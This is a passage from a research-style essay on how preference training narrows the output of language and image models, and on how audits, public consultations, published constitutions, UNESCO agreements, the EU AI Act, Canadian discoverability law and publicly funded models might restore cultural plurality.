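The team tested whether the models were unwilling to give the requested answer or unable to identify it. They showed a model two answers and asked which one expressed a given view. Performance on this test fell at almost the same rate as steerability, and on most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to identify the right answer. Outright refusal to follow the instruction explained only a small share of the failures.

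So the team took versions of Llama 3.1 whose recognition and steerability had fallen almost to zero and fine-tuned them only on recognizing which answer matched which view. After a few updates, both scores rose above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. A developer may therefore be able to keep a narrow default and still restore users' ability to override it. But the recognition questions and steering instructions had similar wording, so some of the improvement may be transfer between similar tasks.

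The training also used only multiple-choice questions. When models wrote freely, steerability declined later, and some versions that no longer picked the opposing answer could still argue for it. Multiple-choice tests may therefore exaggerate how soon a model loses the ability to write in another style. Most of the evidence suggests that released models have a narrow default but that much of the variety can be recovered. However, DanceFlux, the tuned image generator, often failed to follow requests for unconventional pictures, which shows that the loss can affect users.

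Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human answers can also restore variety. But someone has to collect those answers from the tradition in question, and users of a finished chatbot can't do the fine-tuning themselves.

### What kind of variety a request calls for

The kinds of variety that are useful depend on the request. A mourner may want drafts that differ in tone, but every draft should get the dead person's name right. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types according to which differences matter. Responses to a factual question with one correct answer need not differ, solutions to a mathematics problem can differ in method but not in result, and stories can differ in plot, genre or point of view.

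Their method first identifies the type of request and then tells the model what to vary. Both general instructions to be diverse and high temperatures led models to give about two different answers on average to questions with only one correct answer. With this method, the three commercial models they tested consistently gave one answer. The method also produced more meaningful differences than the general instructions did for stories and other open-ended requests.

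The loss in quality depended on how the team measured variety and quality. When they measured variety by counting different words and quality with a general reward model, GPT-4o's answers scored much worse as they became more varied. With measures designed for each type of task, the loss was negligible for GPT-4o and somewhat larger for models with public weights. This is a reason to distrust a general reward model as a judge of unusual writing. However, language models wrote and applied the task-specific quality criteria, and their scores may be too generous.

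The new measure of variety is also less reliable for creative writing than for other tasks. Across all tasks, its results correlated with human annotators' judgments at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embeddings. For creative writing, the measure did worse than embeddings when applied by two of the three language models (0.67 and 0.74 against 0.79) and better when applied by the third (0.87). Only 15 pairs of texts were creative writing, so these differences are uncertain.

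Developers can also use such measures in training. DARLING, a 2025 method, rewards quality and diversity together but applies the same measure of diversity to every task. In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues replaced that measure with their own. The model then gave answers that differed more in useful ways, and it kept its answers uniform where differences would be errors.

### More variety or more traditions

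A model's output can become more varied without representing anyone new. *Cultural Alien Sampler* (Artiles, Yakura and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to do this. It uses two small language models trained on concepts from WikiArt's pictures. One estimates which concepts fit together in a picture, and the other estimates which tend to occur in the same artist's work. The system picks combinations that fit together but that few artists would have used, and an image generator turns them into pictures.

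People rated these pictures about as original as ones based on art students' ideas. The system also repeated itself much less than GPT-4o, which reused 59% of its concepts from one run to another. But the system is designed to avoid artists' habits, so its pictures are not examples of any neglected tradition. It learned which concepts fit together from a mostly Western collection, so even its departures from those habits start from Western art.

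The usual measures of diversity would not capture this distinction. If a model writes 50 completely different English elegies in free verse, the effective number of poems is 50, but they all belong to one tradition. If another model alternates between one elegy and one keen, the effective number of poems and the number of traditions are both two. The first model is better for someone who wants an unusual elegy, and the second is better for someone who wants a keen.

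Counting traditions requires people who know them, because a similarity score can show that two poems differ but not whether one is a keen (an Irish lament for the dead). Bhagat and colleagues used such judges to check stories about India for cultural errors. In a test of pluralism, similar judges could read what a model writes by default and on request, then say whether each piece belongs to their tradition and whether it is good by that tradition's standards.

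## Who could require plural standards, and by what means

Nothing requires a developer to ask people who know keening what they think of a model's laments. The developer chooses the annotators, the test they take and the rule for combining their votes, and can often keep all of this secret. Others could influence these choices through audits, consultations, laws or publicly funded models. Nobody has yet shown that any of these made a model's stories or pictures more varied. The evidence mostly concerns earlier steps, such as whether a consultation changed the rules a developer uses in training.

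### Disclosure and outside audits

The least demanding option is for developers to publish how they made a reward. A useful account would include who judged, how they qualified, how often they disagreed and what share of the disputed comparisons the team discarded. Ma and colleagues published much of this for HPSv3, so Guo and colleagues could criticize the artists' test. Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, found one of the LAION predictor's three training datasets only through an unlisted video, and its documentation was a single sentence.

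Disclosure does not change the reward, so it helps only if someone acts on it, for example by choosing another model or collecting new judgments. It could even work as advertising, since many customers would take "approved by professional artists" as a recommendation.

In an outside audit, someone other than the developer runs the reward model on works from several traditions and compares the scores. Taylor and colleagues needed no permission to do this because anyone can download the LAION predictor, but many companies keep their reward models private. FICDC, a federation of coalitions for cultural diversity, wants public policy to make AI systems auditable. For a reward model, that would mean giving auditors access to its scores.

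An audit can reveal a bias without explaining where it came from, so Taylor and colleagues also traced the predictor's history through documents. The auditor's choice of works also affects the results. Taylor and colleagues point out that the Metropolitan Museum's single department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania is a remnant of the colonial category of "primitive art", and that their own analysis inherits this category. A developer could also train a reward model to do well on a known set of test pictures without changing how it scores other pictures, so auditors would need to keep some of the works secret.

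### Asking the public

Developers can also ask the public what standard a model should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. The experiment builds on Constitutional AI, in which a language model uses written principles, called a constitution, to choose between responses. Those choices supply preference data, so changing the principles can change the reward.

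The team recruited 1,002 American adults, who submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. A program sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted. Each statement then received a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the shares of each group that agree with it:

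score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723, which requires about 85% support in each group if both groups support the statement equally. The examples below are hypothetical and assume that group A has 70% of the participants.

| Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Agreement overall | Score | Included? |
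|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 93.5% | 0.855 | Yes |
| 100% | 50% | 85% | 0.50 | No |
| 40% | 95% | 56.5% | 0.38 | No |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, but that isn't quite right, because in the second example a statement with 85% support overall still fails when half of the smaller group doesn't agree. The rule protects a minority from principles it dislikes, but as the third example shows, it doesn't give the minority a standard of its own. The rule would also become stricter with more groups. With ten groups, 90% support in each gives a score of only 0.35. A constitution for many traditions would therefore contain only what nearly everyone accepts, unless the developer lowered the threshold or wrote separate constitutions.

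Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's principles and the other using Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, but the public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%), and the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. This is good evidence that public input can change a model without making it less capable.

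It is not evidence of pluralism, however, because on opinion surveys the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion.

Under one of the public's principles, the model should choose the response that is "most easily understandable" and gives clear, concise answers. This is sensible for a question about taxes, but in fiction it would count against long or difficult sentences. Anyone running a consultation would need to ask about creative work separately to find out whether people want the same rule there.

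The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI consulted people in more countries but kept more of the decision for itself. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of up to 20 requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a language model that applied the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. Participants agreed with that model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

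Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. OpenAI did not adopt two other changes that participants supported. It declined to allow political messages tailored to particular people, citing the risk of large-scale manipulation, and it put off allowing erotica for consenting adults pending more research.

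The late October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the new wording on political content and keeps both restrictions. So the consultation changed a published rule, but the company decided which requests to accept. There are reasonable grounds for this, since someone ranking four responses isn't asked what would happen if millions of people received tailored propaganda. But OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to the participants, so it can't be sure the new wording is what they wanted.

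The consultation also kept more of the disagreement than the 80% figure suggests. A follow-up paper, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), released the criteria that participants had written or rated for 986 requests. The full version has about 15 criteria per request, some of which conflict. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

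One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny (marriage to several wives) in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, while others wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The shorter version omits both criteria. If a developer used it as a reward, a response would not score higher for explaining the Islamic context.

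The usual accuracy test does not reveal this loss. The full rubric matched the crowd's combined ranking on 75% of pairs and the shorter one on 76%. A combined ranking already hides minority views, so leaving them out of a rubric has little effect on its score. Scoring each rubric against separate groups of participants would be more informative.

Both companies asked mainly about conduct and values, and neither asked which kinds of story or picture a model should produce by default. The same methods could work for creative requests, but the participants would have to include people who know the relevant traditions, and a sample of 1,000 Americans might not include anyone who could judge a keen, for example.

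### A constitution written by the company

Anthropic wrote the constitution it published in January 2026 without a public vote. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five Anthropic employees and "several Claude models" among its authors. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) counted 15 outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses the document directly in training, including to rank responses, so the document can affect the reward.

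A small group can write a more coherent document than a crowd, and can include principles that would not win a vote. Under Claude's constitution, the model should be wary of homogenizing or flattening the world's diversity. That principle is closer to the subject of plural standards than anything OpenAI asked its participants. Anyone can read the constitution and criticize it.

But nobody outside Anthropic can make the company change its constitution. According to Lawfare, the document's significance depends partly on which actors may have a role in shaping and implementing it. There is also little evidence about whether a general warning against homogenization changes what a model writes. Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote many of the lighthouse stories, came out before this constitution, so a simple check would be to repeat Hamilton and Mimno's experiment on later Claude models. Any change in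 the results could have other causes, though, since Anthropic changes much else between models.

Written principles also leave a lot to interpretation, whoever writes them. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes testing models from four developers on more than 300,000 requests that set one principle against another. The test found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in the developers' written rules. A principle favoring diversity can conflict with one favoring clarity, and training then determines which takes priority.

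### What UNESCO's agreements require

In 2005, UNESCO, the United Nations' culture agency, adopted the Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions, which has 161 parties. Most of it affirms what states may do, such as subsidizing local artists or reserving space for local work. The duties are weaker. Under Article 7, parties must "endeavour" to create conditions in which people can make and share their own cultural expressions and have access to those of others. Parties must also report to UNESCO every four years.

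The Convention places no duty on companies, so it can't directly require them to change their reward models. It mainly helps a state that wants to regulate and faces the complaint that culture is just another traded good. The United States, where several leading AI developers are based, voted against the Convention and never joined it.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is specific to AI but not binding. In it, UNESCO asks member states to work with technology companies so that recommendation algorithms make local content more visible and easier to find. UNESCO adopted it a year before ChatGPT was released, and this clause concerns which existing works people see, so applying it to AI-generated writing takes some interpretation.

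UNESCO's *Report of the Independent Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and Culture* (2025), which covers generative models, lists aesthetic homogenization and the exploitative extraction of cultural data among the risks. A developer could easily reduce homogenization by making extraction worse, for instance by copying the work of neglected artists without asking them.

UNESCO's February 2026 monitoring report, which covers more than 120 countries, shows that many governments would find it hard to act. Global Issues' *Generative AI Could Deepen Inequality, Revenue Losses in Creative Industries* (2026) reports that only 48% of the countries surveyed have systems to track what digital culture people consume. The others would struggle to tell whether a rule about local content had worked. Viviana Rangel, a Colombian expert quoted in the same article, said of AI, "Our region doesn't produce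 this kind of technology–it consumes it." A country that doesn't produce AI can regulate what companies sell there, but it has little say over who judges the outputs during training.

### Does the EU AI Act cover preference data?

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and since August 2025 its Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The article does not mention preference data or reward models, but the European Commission explained in a July 2025 notice that the summary should cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning.

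The duty therefore seems to cover preference data, most clearly when a developer trains on it directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). With reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a provider might argue that the comparisons trained only the reward model, a separate program. The notice's mention of alignment weakens that argument, but the wording does not fully rule it out.

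Even on the broad reading, the public summary reveals little about whose taste shaped a model, because the Commission's template covers where data came from but not who judged it. A provider could report that it had bought private datasets without saying whether the annotators were photographers, novelists or students. The template does cover synthetic data and the models that produced it, which could show whether a model had learned from other developers' models, one suspected reason that different models produce similar writing.

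Providers must also keep more detailed technical documentation, including what they designed the model to optimize and how they selected and filtered the data. The form in the EU's voluntary code of practice also has fields for the methods and resources used to annotate data. But this information goes to regulators on request, not to the public, and providers can treat much of it as a trade secret.

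None of these duties requires a provider to keep disputed comparisons or offer more than one style. The Act was written mainly with safety, fundamental rights and copyright in mind, and a regulator could find a provider's paperwork complete even if its model wrote the same story for everyone. Adding annotators' qualifications and how disagreements were handled to the public template would be a modest improvement. It would take little extra work, because a provider that follows the code already has to document how it annotated its data.

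### Rules about discoverability

Canada goes beyond disclosure and regulates defaults, though for streaming services rather than AI generators. The Online Streaming Act of 2023 lets the broadcasting regulator set conditions on how services present programs, including how easily people can discover Canadian programs and original programs in French. The law forbids the regulator to require a specific algorithm or source code, so companies choose how to meet those conditions.

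Quebec passed its own law in December 2025. It covers music and video platforms and makers of connected televisions, and lets the government set requirements for how much original French-language content they offer and how easy it is to find.

A similar rule for AI might have applied to the autocomplete in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, which always suggested Christmas first when people in India wrote about a festival. A regulator could require that Indian users see Indian festivals among the first suggestions. The company could comply by hiring new annotators, adding the user's location to the prompt or weakening the optimization. It could also set a target share for each perspective, as Dierking and colleagues propose.

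The comparison fails when a generator has to write something longer, because a newly generated story has no nationality. A streaming service chooses from a catalog in which every song has a performer and a language, so an official can count the French ones. If officials counted names and places in stories, a developer could satisfy them by moving the lighthouse to Quebec's Gaspé coast and renaming Elias, without changing the plot. The stories that gpt-4o-mini wrote for 236 nationalities would probably have passed such a test, although almost all of them had the same plot. Judges who know local fiction could do better than a count of names and places, but their decisions would be slower and easier to dispute.

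There is little evidence of what such requirements achieve, even for streaming, and Quebec's law is very new. Radio offers a longer record, since French-language stations in Canada have long had to devote 65% of their popular vocal music to songs in French. Such a quota guarantees airtime, but it doesn't show what listeners choose for themselves.

A more basic objection is that a government that regulates defaults has to decide what counts as its culture. Leonard Cohen, one of Montreal's most famous songwriters, recorded mostly in English, so his songs would do little to meet a French-language target. Governments can also use the definition for political control. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". This binding local standard makes outputs less plural. The Convention's first principle is that no one may use it to infringe human rights such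 as freedom of expression, but a government can restrict expression without invoking the Convention. Rules that require companies to offer a choice of defaults carry less of this risk than rules that prescribe a single default.

### Public models and datasets

Governments can also pay for models and data. In 2023 Singapore announced a S$70 million program that supports SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Public money can also pay for tests such as *Kalahi* (Montalan and colleagues, 2024), a set of 150 prompts about situations that Filipinos are likely to meet. Filipinos answered 89.1% of them correctly, while the best language model answered 46.0%. A developer can use such a test to find out whether a model lacks local knowledge, but not whether its stories are varied.

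In a project started by the Norwegian government, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained language models with and without various kinds of copyrighted Norwegian text. They report in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* that books and newspapers improved results on a range of Norwegian tests, while fiction may have made them worse.

The result for fiction shows how a public project could accidentally narrow a model. A ministry that chose training data by its effect on an average test score might leave out novels, including the kind of Norwegian children's book that Rettberg worries about losing. A test score is also a standard, and a government that pays for a model needs to decide whether it wants better answers, a wider range of stories or both.

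The Norwegian experiment changed the models' training text, which affects the starting distribution π₀, but it did not test a reward. A model trained on thousands of Norwegian books may still lose much of their variety if its developer then tunes it on preferences from elsewhere. Public bodies could therefore do more by paying for expert judgments, which are expensive and which small traditions are least able to supply. They could publish every judgment separately, as PRISM and Community Alignment do, so that developers would not have to accept one official average.

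Someone would still have to choose the experts. A ministry or cultural association will tend to pick recognized figures, whose taste may differ from that of younger artists, rural performers or people who have left the country. Taylor and colleagues cite research showing that measuring models against national value surveys can flatten differences within a culture. Averaging the judgments of ten recognized experts would flatten differences within a tradition in the same way. Keeping the experts' disagreements in the data would help, as would letting people nominate themselves, but no selection method can include everyone who has a claim to speak for a tradition.

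### Inclusion without consent

Some artists may not want a model to learn their tradition at all. Taylor and colleagues found that the AVA dataset used pictures and scores from a contest site without the agreement of the photographers or voters. They warn that adding neglected art to training data could worsen the harms of image generators. UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026) describes the financial pressure AI is already putting on artists.

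The law does not always let creators block the copying of their work for AI datasets. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court rejected a photographer's claim against LAION for copying one of his pictures while building a dataset. *Artificial intelligence and creativity*, Alexandra Xanthaki's 2025 report as the UN's Special Rapporteur on cultural rights, argues that states must urgently set limits on corporations that use AI for profit. One possible limit is a requirement to pay authors, and de la Rosa and colleagues suggest that measurements like theirs could help set that compensation.

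Payment works less well for a tradition that belongs to no single author. A singer can license a recording of a lament, but others in the community may think that only mourners should perform it. If a developer respects their objection, its model will write that kind of lament badly or not at all. Auditors who check only for missing traditions will count this as a fault.
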